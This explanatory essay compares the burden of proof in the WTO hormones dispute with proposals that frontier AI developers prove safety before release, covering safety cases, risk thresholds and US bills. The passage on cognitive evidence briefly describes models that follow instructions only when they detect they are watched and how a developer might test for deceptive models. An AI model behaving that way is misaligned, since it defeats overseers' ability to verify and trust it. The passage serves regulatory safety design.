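# The burden of proof in the WTO hormones case and in proposals that AI developers prove safety

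## What was the hormones dispute about, and what does a burden of proof decide?

A burden of proof determines which side loses on a point if the evidence does not settle it. In January 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes between governments, applied such a rule to a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. It held that a state challenging another state's health measure must first show that the measure breaks the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on measures that protect human, animal or plant life from risks such as food contaminants, pests and diseases. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) also contain a burden of proof. They would require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to show a regulator that a system is safe before training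 or releasing it.

### Burden, standard and prima facie case

A tenant moves out, and the landlord keeps part of the deposit to pay for a burn on the kitchen worktop. The tenant says the burn was already there when they moved in. Neither of them took photographs and nobody else saw the kitchen, so whoever has the burden of proof loses the dispute over the money.

Now suppose the landlord has the burden of proof and a dated photograph of a clean worktop, taken the week before the tenant arrived. The photograph makes a prima facie case, which means evidence and argument strong enough to win unless the other side refutes them. The tenant loses if they stay silent, but if they answer with an old email complaining about the burn, someone must weigh the email against the photograph.

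The standard of proof then determines how strongly the evidence must favour the landlord. American civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had to prove that its sales staff fell outside the rules on overtime pay. The lower courts demanded "clear and convincing" evidence, and the company lost. The US Supreme Court left the burden on the company but lowered the standard to the ordinary one, and sent the case back. It reasoned that the ordinary standard lets both sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion", and that courts should keep stricter standards for exceptional cases, such as when a government tries to take away someone's citizenship.

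Courts seldom put numbers on these standards, but numbers make it easier to see how burden and standard work together. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the tenant caused the burn, and let *t* be the threshold that the standard sets. If the landlord has the burden, the landlord wins only if *p* is greater than *t*. If the tenant has it, the tenant wins only if 1 − *p* is greater than *t*. Moving the burden therefore changes the winner only when the evidence is inconclusive, meaning that *p* is anywhere from 1 − *t* to *t*. A more demanding standard widens that range. When *t* is 0.5, the range includes only an exact tie, but when *t* is 0.9, it runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

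Lawyers also use "burden of proof" for two things. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, another US Supreme Court decision, O'Connor (2005) distinguished the burden of production, the duty to come forward with evidence at a given stage, from the burden of persuasion, the risk of losing if the evidence is closely balanced. The landlord's photograph meets the burden of production, but the landlord still loses if the email leaves the evidence evenly balanced. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* uses "burden of proof" only for the burden of production, while O'Connor's opinion uses it only for the burden of persuasion.

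*Schaffer* shows how the burden of proof can change the outcome of a case. Brian Schaffer's parents challenged a Maryland school district's education plan for their son, who had learning disabilities, and sought repayment of private school fees. An administrative judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district had the burden, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief, and they lost.

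O'Connor added that very few cases are so evenly balanced. She thought the parents' most plausible argument was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. She answered that the law already required schools to open their records and gave parents a right to an independent evaluation. The usual rule, that whoever asks for a change must prove the case for it, is easier to defend when the other side must share what it knows.

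### The European ban and the Codex standards

The WTO panel report in the American case, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), traces the ban to food scares in the 1970s. French veal producers had illegally used the synthetic hormone DES, and in Italy veal was suspected of causing hormonal irregularities reported in adolescents. Consumer groups called for a boycott. In 1981 the Council of the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, banned the use of hormonal substances in farm animals. It left five growth hormones to national rules until scientists had examined them.

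A scientific group led by G.E. Lamming reported in 1982 that three natural hormones would not harm consumers if farmers used them under appropriate conditions, and asked for more data on two synthetic ones. In 1984 the European Commission proposed allowing controlled use of the natural hormones, but the European Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal. The Council banned all five hormones for growth promotion in 1985. A court struck down that directive on procedural grounds, and the Council adopted it again in March 1988. The ban covered both European and imported meat. Vets could still give the natural hormones to treat animals or manage breeding.

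In 1989 a parliamentary inquiry defended the ban for reasons the scientists had largely left aside. Its members thought only a ban could restore confidence in meat. They also doubted that farmers would keep to the strict conditions on which the scientists' reassuring conclusions depended, and feared wrong doses and unsupervised injections. In 1995 a scientific conference organised by the Commission again found no evidence of a health risk from the natural hormones, and found that residues of the two synthetic ones were well below the levels regarded as safe.

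The United States allowed farmers to use all five, and a sixth, melengestrol acetate (MGA), to make cattle grow faster. Farmers add MGA to the feed and implant the others as pellets in the animal's ear, which the slaughterhouse discards.

| Hormone | Origin | Action | Codex standard of 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestradiol-17β | Natural | Produces female characteristics | No limit considered necessary |
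| Progesterone | Natural | Maintains pregnancy | No limit considered necessary |
| Testosterone | Natural | Produces male characteristics | No limit considered necessary |
| Zeranol | Synthetic | Mimics oestradiol-17β | Intake up to 0.5 µg per kg of body weight a day |
| Trenbolone | Synthetic | Mimics testosterone | Intake up to 0.02 µg per kg of body weight a day |
| MGA | Synthetic | Mimics progesterone | None |

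The standards in the table come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food-standards body that two United Nations agencies run jointly and whose members are governments. A separate committee of independent scientists does the technical work. To set an acceptable daily intake, the committee takes a dose that has no observable effect in a suitable animal and divides it by a safety factor, generally 100. The result for zeranol was 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. A person of 70 kilograms who eats half a kilogram of meat every day stays within that limit if the meat contains at most 70 micrograms of zeranol per kilogram. Average residues in properly treated cattle never exceeded 0.2 micrograms per kilogram in muscle or 10 in liver.

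The committee saw no need for a limit on the natural hormones, because laboratories could not in practice tell the added hormone from the animal's own and the extra amounts were too small to have a hormonal effect in people. The governments that belong to Codex were more divided than the scientists. They voted down standards for four of the hormones in 1991, then voted to adopt standards for five in June 1995.

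### What the SPS Agreement asks of a health measure

Codex standards are voluntary, but the SPS Agreement, in force since 1 January 1995, gave them legal weight. In a guide reprinted with the treaty in *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017), the WTO's staff write that the agreement aims to let each government choose its own level of health protection without letting it use health rules to shield domestic producers. Most of the hormones case concerned five provisions and one exception.

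Article 2.2 contains the basic obligation. A WTO member may apply a health measure only as far as necessary to protect life or health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence".

Article 3 covers international standards, which for food safety are those of Codex. Article 3.1 requires members to base their measures on these standards where they exist, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to a standard is presumed to be consistent with the treaty. Article 3.3 lets a member adopt a stricter measure if it has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection in accordance with Article 5, but the member must still comply with the rest of the treaty.

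Under Article 5.1, members must base their measures on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". For substances in food, an annex defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the potential for adverse effects on human or animal health. The treaty does not require a government to prove that harm will occur.

Article 5.7 makes an exception for cases where the scientific evidence is insufficient. A member may then adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The article gives limited effect to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Europe expressly told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7.

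None of these articles names the side that must prove compliance or breach.

### The complaints and the panel reports of 1997

In 1987 the United States raised the ban under an earlier trade agreement and asked for a group of technical experts to examine the science. Europe objected that the agreement hardly covered methods of production, and the request failed. From January 1989 the United States charged duties of 100 per cent on a list of European products. According to the case note *European Communities restrictions on imports of beef treated with hormones*, the dispute became the first that the WTO addressed under its new food-safety agreement.

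Only governments can bring WTO disputes. A member that challenges a measure (the complainant) must first seek consultations with the member that maintains it (the respondent). If consultations fail, the complainant can ask the members' Dispute Settlement Body for a panel. A panel hears both sides, can consult scientists, and reports on facts and law. Under the rules of the time, the members adopted a report within 60 days unless they agreed unanimously to reject it or one of the parties appealed. An appeal could raise only questions of law, so a party unhappy with the panel's view of the science could not simply reargue it.

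The United States asked for consultations in January 1996 and obtained a panel in May. Canada obtained its own in October, with the same three panellists. In February 1997 the panellists questioned scientific experts for both cases together. They asked for each expert's own view instead of a consensus.

In the findings that Weiler and colleagues reprint, the United States argued that Europe had to produce evidence of a risk and of a risk assessment, while Europe argued that the United States had to show that the hormones were safe. The panel held that the United States first had to make a prima facie case that the ban broke the treaty, and that the burden then shifted to Europe to show that its measures met the requirements. It relied on the words "Members shall ensure that", which open several of the obligations, and on the presumption in Article 3.2 in favour of measures that conform to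 international standards. The panel reasoned that this presumption would make little sense unless governments otherwise had to justify their measures. It also read Article 3.3 as an exception, so Europe had to justify its ban under that article once the United States had shown that a standard existed and that the ban did not follow it.

On this reading, the burden that shifted to Europe was to prove its own compliance, not merely to reply. Europe would lose if it could not prove this.

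For the five hormones with Codex standards, the central finding hardly depended on who bore the burden of proof. The panel assumed in Europe's favour that the reports Europe cited, including Lamming's, counted as risk assessments. But every report that dealt specifically with growth promotion had found the hormones safe, most on condition of good practice, and the panel's experts agreed, so a ban could not be based on those reports.

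The burden of proof mattered more on the question of misuse. Europe said that farmers might not follow good practice. This was a serious point, since the reassuring studies mostly assumed that they would. But Europe had submitted no assessment of how misuse of these hormones would affect consumers, and the panel counted this against it. Some of the experts thought misuse would be more common under a ban than under controlled use. Europe also argued that no study had proved beyond doubt that there was no risk, and that it accepted no risk. The panel answered that even the ban could not achieve zero risk, because illegal use might continue, and that the precautionary principle could not override Article 5.1.

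The two reports, published on 18 August 1997, found breaches of Articles 3.1, 5.1 and 5.5. Article 5.5 forbids arbitrary differences in the level of protection between situations if those differences lead to discrimination or disguised trade barriers. Europe appealed on 24 September. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), its first objection concerned the burden of proof. Europe argued that health measures called for no special rule. It also argued that Article 3.3 was not an exception, since the treaty recognised each member's right to choose its own level of protection.

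Europe also objected to the panel's handling of MGA, for which there was neither a Codex standard nor a study before the panel. It complained that the panel had found a prima facie case against the ban even though the United States and Canada had refused to hand over their own studies of MGA, calling them confidential. The panel had earlier declined to ask for the studies behind the American approvals because it thought them irrelevant to the European measures. In *Schaffer*, by contrast, the side with the burden had a right to see the other side's files. The Appellate Body heard the appeal in November 1997. It also found against the ban, according to the US Trade Representative's summary of the dispute, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, but it disagreed with the panel about who had to prove what.

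## Who had to prove what at the WTO, and why did the European ban still fail?

The Appellate Body ruled that the United States and Canada had to make a case against the ban before Europe had to defend it. Europe won on the burden of proof but still lost the dispute, because the treaty required a risk assessment that supported the ban and Europe had not presented one.

### Why the Appellate Body rejected the panel's rule

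The panel cited an earlier WTO ruling on American import limits for shirts and blouses for the rule that the complainant must present its case first. But it then added that the SPS Agreement puts the burden of proof on whichever member imposes a health measure. The Appellate Body wrote in its 1998 report that this addition reduced the panel's citation to "little more than lip-service", and it rejected all three of the panel's grounds for the addition.

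The panel had relied first on the words "Members shall ensure that". The Appellate Body saw no connection, logical or otherwise, between a government's promise to meet a requirement and who must prove a breach in litigation. Treaties consist largely of such promises, so if a promise were enough to shift the burden of proof, respondents would bear it in most disputes.

The panel had also cited Article 5.8. Under it, a member whose exports suffer from another member's health measure may ask for the reasons, and the other member must give them. The panel conceded that the article had more to do with transparency than with legal justification. The Appellate Body pointed out that such a request would normally come before litigation, and that the answer might help the exporting country build its prima facie case. Read that way, Article 5.8 makes it fairer to leave the burden on the complainant.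 In *Schaffer*, O'Connor defended the parents' burden on similar grounds, because the law gave them access to the school's records.

Finally, the panel inferred from the presumption in Article 3.2 that a government must justify any measure that departs from an international standard. The Appellate Body called this a non sequitur. A government that departs from the standard loses the benefit of the presumption, but the complainant still bears the ordinary burden of proof. The presumption might encourage governments to follow international standards, but a special burden of proof would punish those that don't.

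### The right to be stricter than Codex

The panel also reached the same result by reading Article 3.3, which covers stricter measures, as an exception to Article 3.1. In older trade law, a government that invokes an exception to justify a trade restriction has to prove that the exception applies.

The Appellate Body disagreed with the panel's reading of the two articles. Article 3.1 leaves out the situations that Article 3.3 covers, so a government that chooses a higher level of protection is exercising what the Appellate Body called an "autonomous right", rather than breaking a rule and asking to be excused. Calling Article 3.3 an exception would not, by itself, relieve a complainant of making a prima facie case.

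| What the government does | Article | Who starts with the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the international standard in full | 3.2 | The complainant, who must also overcome a presumption that the measure is lawful |
| Adopts some elements of the standard | 3.1 | The complainant |
| Sets its own, different level of protection | 3.3 | The complainant |

The panel had conflated the first two rows by reading "based on" a standard to mean "conform to" it. That reading would have made voluntary Codex standards legally binding, and the Appellate Body would not lightly assume that sovereign states had agreed to the heavier obligation.

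Article 3.3 allowed Europe to seek more protection than Codex offered, but Europe still needed a risk assessment that supported the ban. Europe argued that it had a scientific justification and so did not need a risk assessment under Article 5.1. The Appellate Body remarked that Article 3.3 was "not a model of clarity", but the article's last sentence requires stricter measures to comply with every other provision of the treaty, including Article 5.1.

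### What the complainants had to show

The United States and Canada had to make a prima facie case that the ban lacked the risk assessment that Article 5.1 requires, but they did not have to prove that the hormones were safe. The panel had excused them from making the prima facie case and required Europe to prove that an assessment existed.

In footnote 180, the Appellate Body found that the panel's mistake had made no difference for the five hormones other than MGA. After studying the panel record, it was satisfied that the complainants had made their prima facie case even though the panel had not asked them to. The footnote does not identify the evidence, but the most likely candidates are the reassuring reports that Europe itself had submitted.

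The Appellate Body also reduced what Europe had to show in reply. The panel had required proof that European authorities took a risk assessment into account when they adopted or kept the ban, and it had noted that the preambles to the European laws mentioned no scientific studies. The Appellate Body found that the treaty did not require this proof. A government may rely on an assessment by another government or an international organisation, even one it did not consult at the time. There must be a "rational relationship" between the measure and the assessment, meaning that the assessment's results must reasonably support the measure.

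A risk assessment may reach more than one conclusion, and a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The Appellate Body thought this especially reasonable when a risk is life-threatening and appears imminent.

The Appellate Body also ruled that a panel may not require a risk to be of any minimum size. The panel had used "probability" as a synonym for the treaty's "potential", and had written of an "identifiable risk" without defining it. The Appellate Body said that "potential" refers to what is possible. But it agreed with the panel that theoretical uncertainty is not a risk that a government can assess under Article 5.1. Science can never establish with absolute certainty that a substance will not cause harm, so if this uncertainty counted, a government could use it to justify a ban on any substance.

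### The cancer evidence and Dr Lucier's estimate

Europe's best evidence concerned cancer and came from reviews that the International Agency for Research on Cancer published in 1987, and from articles and opinions by individual scientists. The Appellate Body accepted that these showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones. However, none of them evaluated residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth, and the treaty defines a risk assessment for food in terms of what is present in the food. The panel's experts had also said that the Codex scientists considered the agency's data before reaching their own, reassuring conclusions.

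One of those experts, Dr Lucier, did give a figure for treated meat. Lucier said that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases would be related to oestrogens from all outside sources, including eggs, plants, fungi and meat, and one would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens as prescribed.

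In footnote 182 the Appellate Body applied this rate to the 371 million people who lived in the European Union in 1995:

371 million people × 1 case per million = 371 cases

The Appellate Body wrote in a footnote that there could be "up to" 371 cases if Lucier's estimate was realistic. But his rate was for women, and the footnote applied it to everyone. Counting only women, about half the population, gives roughly 190. The rate also covers a woman's whole lifetime, so the cases would be spread over many years.

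The estimate failed to save the ban because Lucier did not claim to have carried out or supervised research on hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. Studies that had examined those residues reached the opposite conclusion, and the Appellate Body held that a single opinion without such research behind it was not enough to overturn them. It had just held that neither a small estimate nor a minority view was fatal to a ban, so it did not reject Lucier's estimate on those grounds.

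### MGA and the risk of misuse

The Appellate Body described "an almost complete absence of evidence" on the sixth hormone, MGA. Europe argued that MGA mimics progesterone, so the cancer agency's work on that family of hormones was relevant. But Europe had submitted no study of how closely MGA resembles the rest of the family, or of what its residues do to people who eat the meat.

The panel had to decide whether an assessment of MGA existed, and nobody had submitted one. With no evidence either way, the complainants should have lost on this point, but Europe lost instead. This is the hardest part of the decision to reconcile with the ruling on the burden of proof. Footnote 180 expressly leaves MGA out, and the Appellate Body upheld the panel on this point without explaining how the complainants had made a prima facie case. Because Europe was obliged to have an assessment, it bore the consequences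 of the missing evidence, even though the complainants had kept their own studies of MGA confidential.

Europe did a little better on the risk that farmers would ignore good practice when using the hormones. The panel had reasoned that this risk was a matter for "risk management", not a scientific risk assessment. The Appellate Body replied that the treaty never mentions risk management, and that an assessment may cover risks "in the real world where people live and work and die". It inferred that the hormones might or might not be safe if farmers didn't follow good practice, and the United States and Canada accepted this at the hearing.

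Europe had still not assessed the danger. The parliamentary inquiry of 1989 may have looked at it scientifically, but Europe gave the panel none of the original studies. One paper from the 1995 conference offered a framework for analysing abuse and problems of control, but did not investigate what was happening at Europe's borders or in the exporting countries. The Appellate Body wrote that the paper was at best the beginning of an assessment. It concluded that the ban broke Article 5.1 and therefore Article 3.3, although it reversed the panel's finding of arbitrary differences in protection under Article 5.5.

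### Precaution

Europe also argued that the precautionary principle had become a rule of customary international law, which binds states whether or not a treaty mentions it. On that view, Article 5.1 did not require the world's scientists to agree about a risk, and a government could be cautious in assessing it. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach", not a principle. Canada thought it might become a general principle of law in future.

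The Appellate Body declined to settle the matter, saying it would probably be imprudent to take a position on this "important, but abstract, question." It noted that the International Court of Justice had not identified precaution as one of the new norms of environmental law in its recent decision on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

The Appellate Body decided how the precautionary principle relates to the SPS Agreement. The principle is reflected in Article 5.7, the exception for provisional measures, and in the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognise a government's right to be more cautious than international standards. A panel deciding whether a measure has enough scientific support should remember that responsible governments tend to be cautious when harm could be irreversible. But the treaty does not make precaution a separate justification for measures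 that break its other rules, so the principle could not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2. Precaution could make a panel more receptive to Europe's evidence, but Europe still needed a risk assessment.

### Who must prove that the science is insufficient?

Because Europe had not relied on Article 5.7, the 1998 ruling left open who has the burden of proof under that article. A panel took up the question in *EC–Biotech* (2006), a dispute over European restrictions on genetically modified crops. According to Oliva (2006), this was the first WTO report to specifically address the nature of Article 5.7. The panel treated the article as a right rather than an exception, much as the Appellate Body had treated Article 3.3, so a complainant would have to show that a provisional measure failed one of the article's conditions. Oliva doubted that the new label would change much. The national bans in that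 case still failed, because European scientific committees had already assessed the crops and the panel found the evidence sufficient.

Broude (2007), in *Genetically modified rules*, objected that the *EC–Biotech* panel used the distinction between rules, exceptions and autonomous rights to decide which of the treaty's obligations applied. Until then, the distinction had mainly caused problems over the burden of proof.

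### Europe as the complainant

Europe did not lift the hormone ban after losing in 1998, and the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory duties with the WTO's permission. In 2003, after new scientific reviews, Europe replaced the ban with a permanent ban on oestradiol-17β, which it said now rested on a proper risk assessment, and a provisional ban on the other five hormones under Article 5.7. The United States and Canada were not persuaded and kept their duties, so Europe brought a complaint against them. Europe was now the complainant, but the case still depended on whether its own bans were lawful.

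The panel first presumed that Europe had complied in good faith, and found that the United States and Canada had rebutted that presumption. It then said that the two sides' presumptions had "neutralized" each other, so each party had to prove its own allegations. In its report on the appeal, *United States* (WTO, 2008), usually known as *Continued Suspension*, the Appellate Body complained that it was difficult to tell from this who had to prove what.

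The Appellate Body divided the burden. Europe had to describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the faults found in 1998. The United States and Canada had to prove anything else they alleged against it. For the provisional ban, Europe therefore had to identify the gaps in the science that prevented a proper risk assessment. The Appellate Body limited this division to disputes about compliance after retaliation, so it did not settle who has the burden under Article 5.7 in an ordinary case.

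The 2008 report also changed how panels should handle scientific disagreement. A panel should check that the scientific view a government relies on comes from a qualified and respected source, that its reasoning is coherent, and that its conclusions support the measure, but the panel must not decide for itself which science is correct.

The panel had also held that, where international standards exist, only a "critical mass" of new evidence could make the existing evidence insufficient under Article 5.7. The Appellate Body thought this came close to requiring a scientific revolution. In its view, new evidence was enough if it came from a respected source and cast doubt on whether the existing evidence still allowed an objective assessment.

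Its example was a 1994 study by Klein and colleagues, who used a test 100 times more sensitive than earlier ones and found much less natural oestradiol in young children than scientists had assumed. If children produce less of the hormone themselves, a given amount from meat might matter more. One of the panel's experts called the new tests a "quantum leap". Another said nobody had yet validated the method adequately, but accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than previously thought. The panel had dismissed the study partly because it measured only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones under the provisional ban. The Appellate Body said the panel should have examined further what the finding meant for those five.

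In 2008, the WTO's Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against both new bans and found that the institutional ties of two experts had compromised the panel's impartiality. But the facts were so contested that the Appellate Body could not complete the analysis, and it made no finding on whether either ban complied with the treaty. The 1998 ruling stayed in force, and the Appellate Body recommended another round of proceedings.

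### Criticism and defence of the prima facie test

Critics complain that WTO tribunals have said little about the burden of proof beyond the basic rule that the complainant must make a prima facie case. They also argue that panels have treated similar treaty provisions differently without a convincing reason.

The hormones rulings give these critics some support. The Appellate Body defined a prima facie case only by its effect, so a government cannot tell from the definition how much evidence it needs, and footnote 180 contains no worked example.

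The 1998 report is also unclear about how much of the burden passes to the respondent. In one place the Appellate Body wrote that the respondent takes on the burden of showing that it complied with the treaty, and in another that it must bring forward evidence and arguments to disprove the claim. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the complainant loses if only the burden of production has passed, but the respondent loses if the burden of persuasion has passed too. The Appellate Body did not have to choose in the hormones case because it did not regard the evidence on the five hormones as close.

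The Appellate Body came closest to defending its approach in 2008, when it explained why the burden should not fall automatically on whoever starts a case. Both sides had a duty to get their disagreement over compliance resolved, and a rule that penalised whichever went first would discourage both. It preferred to consider the nature of the claim, which side was in a position to prove a point, and what procedural fairness required. These reasons explain more than the bare formula, but they make the outcome harder to predict. According to a WTO news item (2008), Europe welcomed the report as a clarification of the burden of proof, while the United States and Canada said that the report's rules on it had no basis.

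The governments eventually settled the dispute by negotiation. In agreements with the United States in 2009 and Canada in 2011, Europe kept its ban but opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the two countries gave up their retaliatory duties.

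## What would AI developers have to prove under the proposals?

At the WTO, another government had to make a case against Europe's hormone ban before Europe had to defend it. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI would reverse that order by requiring the developer to prove safety first. The proposals differ in how much the developer would have to show and to whom, and at least one leaves the burden of proof with the government.

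### From evidence of danger to evidence of safety

The idea developed out of a disagreement about model evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Some people who worked on these tests assumed that a company could release a model if an independent team had found nothing wrong with it. This puts the burden of proof on the testers, so a model passes by default if the tests are poor or the team runs out of time. Critics argued that the company should have to produce evidence that its model is safe, and that a government or government-approved body should review that evidence.

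Proponents usually compared AI with medicines, which a manufacturer may not sell until it has given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that they are safe. Some preferred to cite aviation, because critics accuse the FDA of holding back useful drugs. They agreed less about the standard of proof. Some wanted the criminal standard, beyond a reasonable doubt. Others referred only to a burden of evidence, because they doubted that anyone could prove a model safe.

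Wasil and colleagues, in *Affirmative safety* (2024), turned the idea into an outline for a regulator. The regulator would list the kinds of harm it cared about and set a maximum acceptable risk for each. A developer would then have to show that its way of building and deploying AI kept every risk below the limit. The paper offers these limits as illustrations:

| Example limit | Harms |
|---|---|
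| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks that threaten national security, other major national security threats, widespread loss of control over AI |
| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, widespread increases in discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | Unexpected economic shock, unprecedented concentration of power |

Wasil and colleagues take their models from nuclear power, aviation and electrical engineering, and note that regulators often want positive evidence of safety even for infant cribs. In the United States, the designer of a nuclear reactor must show that serious core damage is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. An international standard for electronic safety systems grades failures by how often they happen, from "frequent" to "incredible", and by how much harm they do.

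The nuclear limit is expressed in years, but the example limits for AI have no unit. The unit affects how much total risk a limit allows. Suppose the limit were 1 in 100,000 for each model, and companies released 50 models in a year, each exactly at the limit and with independent risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe from those models would be about 1 in 2,000.

Besides setting a limit on the risk, a regulator would have to choose a standard of proof, which is how sure it must be that the risk is within that limit. For example, a filter might be allowed to let through no more than one dangerous request in 100,000. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To get that chance below 5 per cent when *r* is 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. If the regulator accepts a 50 per cent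 chance, about 69,000 tests are enough, so the stricter standard requires more than four times as much testing for the same limit.

### What a developer would submit

Developers can measure how often a filter fails, but they can't run 300,000 trials to measure the risk of a pandemic. For most of the harms in the table, a developer would have to argue from indirect evidence, and Wasil and colleagues describe several kinds.

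Behavioural evidence comes from what a model does when people test it. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps train the model for a task by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or has only learned to produce answers that a novice would believe.

Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. It matters because two models can give identical answers for different reasons. One may always follow instructions, while the other does so only when it detects that somebody is watching. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing the developer's tools on, say, 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, using only situations in which all of them behave alike. A developer that can still pick out the deceptive ones has shown that its tools detect something that ordinary testing would miss. At the time of publication, Wasil and colleagues had found no research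 on the inner workings of neural networks that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the model and might include a mathematical proof that a training method guarantees some property. The regulator could also ask how well the company protects its secrets, whether its staff take safety seriously, and how it would respond to an emergency.

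A safety case organises this material into an argument. The method is common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) explains how AI developers could use it. The paper distinguishes a safety case's scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a chatbot. The scope is the model with its current safeguards, available only through the company's own website. The objective is to keep the risk that it helps someone make a biological weapon below the regulator's limit. The company could argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help, and support this with tests in which novices attempt parts of the work with and without it. If the model has the knowledge, the company has to argue that its safeguards will stop dangerous requests. A thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards, so the company also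 needs evidence about its computer security.

Setting the argument out like this shows a reviewer where to challenge it. The reviewer can dispute a test result, or accept every result and point to a missing step. If the company later lets the chatbot run laboratory equipment, the old safety case no longer covers the chatbot. In WTO terms, a good safety case is the developer's prima facie case, and the reviewer tries to refute it.

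All this assumes that somebody has set a limit. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues (2025) recommend such thresholds for a range of risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and models that act autonomously. Because data are scarce and models improve quickly, they advise setting "good, not perfect" thresholds before any harm occurs.

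The Seoul promise let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could make its burden of proof as light as it liked, however carefully it then argued its case. Wasil and colleagues avoid this by having the regulator set the thresholds.

### The American bills

Licensing lost support in Washington and has since regained it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once publicly called for licences for powerful models, and that the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate them. The rules that survived mostly required companies to write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce risks.

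The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that by late 2026 President Trump had set up what amounts to a licensing regime for AI models, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. It says the administration decides what standards new models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have them.

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would give such decisions a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

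Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release distributed by Targeted News Service. The act comes closest to affirmative safety, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's work, would evaluate the model. Under a rule like this, delay and doubt normally count against the developer, because the model stays off the market until it is approved. But how much the developer has to prove depends on the test for approval. If the regulator had to approve every model that it could not show to be dangerous, the burden of proof would return to the government.

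The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. She said AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But the draft would have the government do much of the checking. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before deployment, including models that only the company's own staff would use.

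As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft contains two tests. Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. A model whose safety is uncertain could fail the first test because the developer has not shown that it meets the standards, yet pass the second because the Secretary has not found it dangerous. Whether a developer must prove safety before an ordinary release therefore depends on which test governs that release.

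The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, regulate development by making companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model, which Jacobs describes as one for "serious and immediate danger", would begin almost at once. So for the first year and a half, the government would mostly be looking for evidence of danger, as testers did under the older approach to evaluation.

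The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to submit to continuing assessments by licensed verifiers. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that the verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework, if followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. The original bill, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), had sponsors from both parties and imposed heavier duties on larger developers. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

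A company could therefore satisfy the verifiers without proving that any particular model was safe. The bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. According to BillTrack50, a service that follows legislation, the Commerce Secretary could use an emergency power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so in that case the government, rather than the company, would need evidence.

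Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. The new version still relies on independent verifiers. According to Hashim and colleagues, it is the least prescriptive of the three current bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original would have overridden many state laws on AI risk, but none of the current bills overrides stronger state laws.

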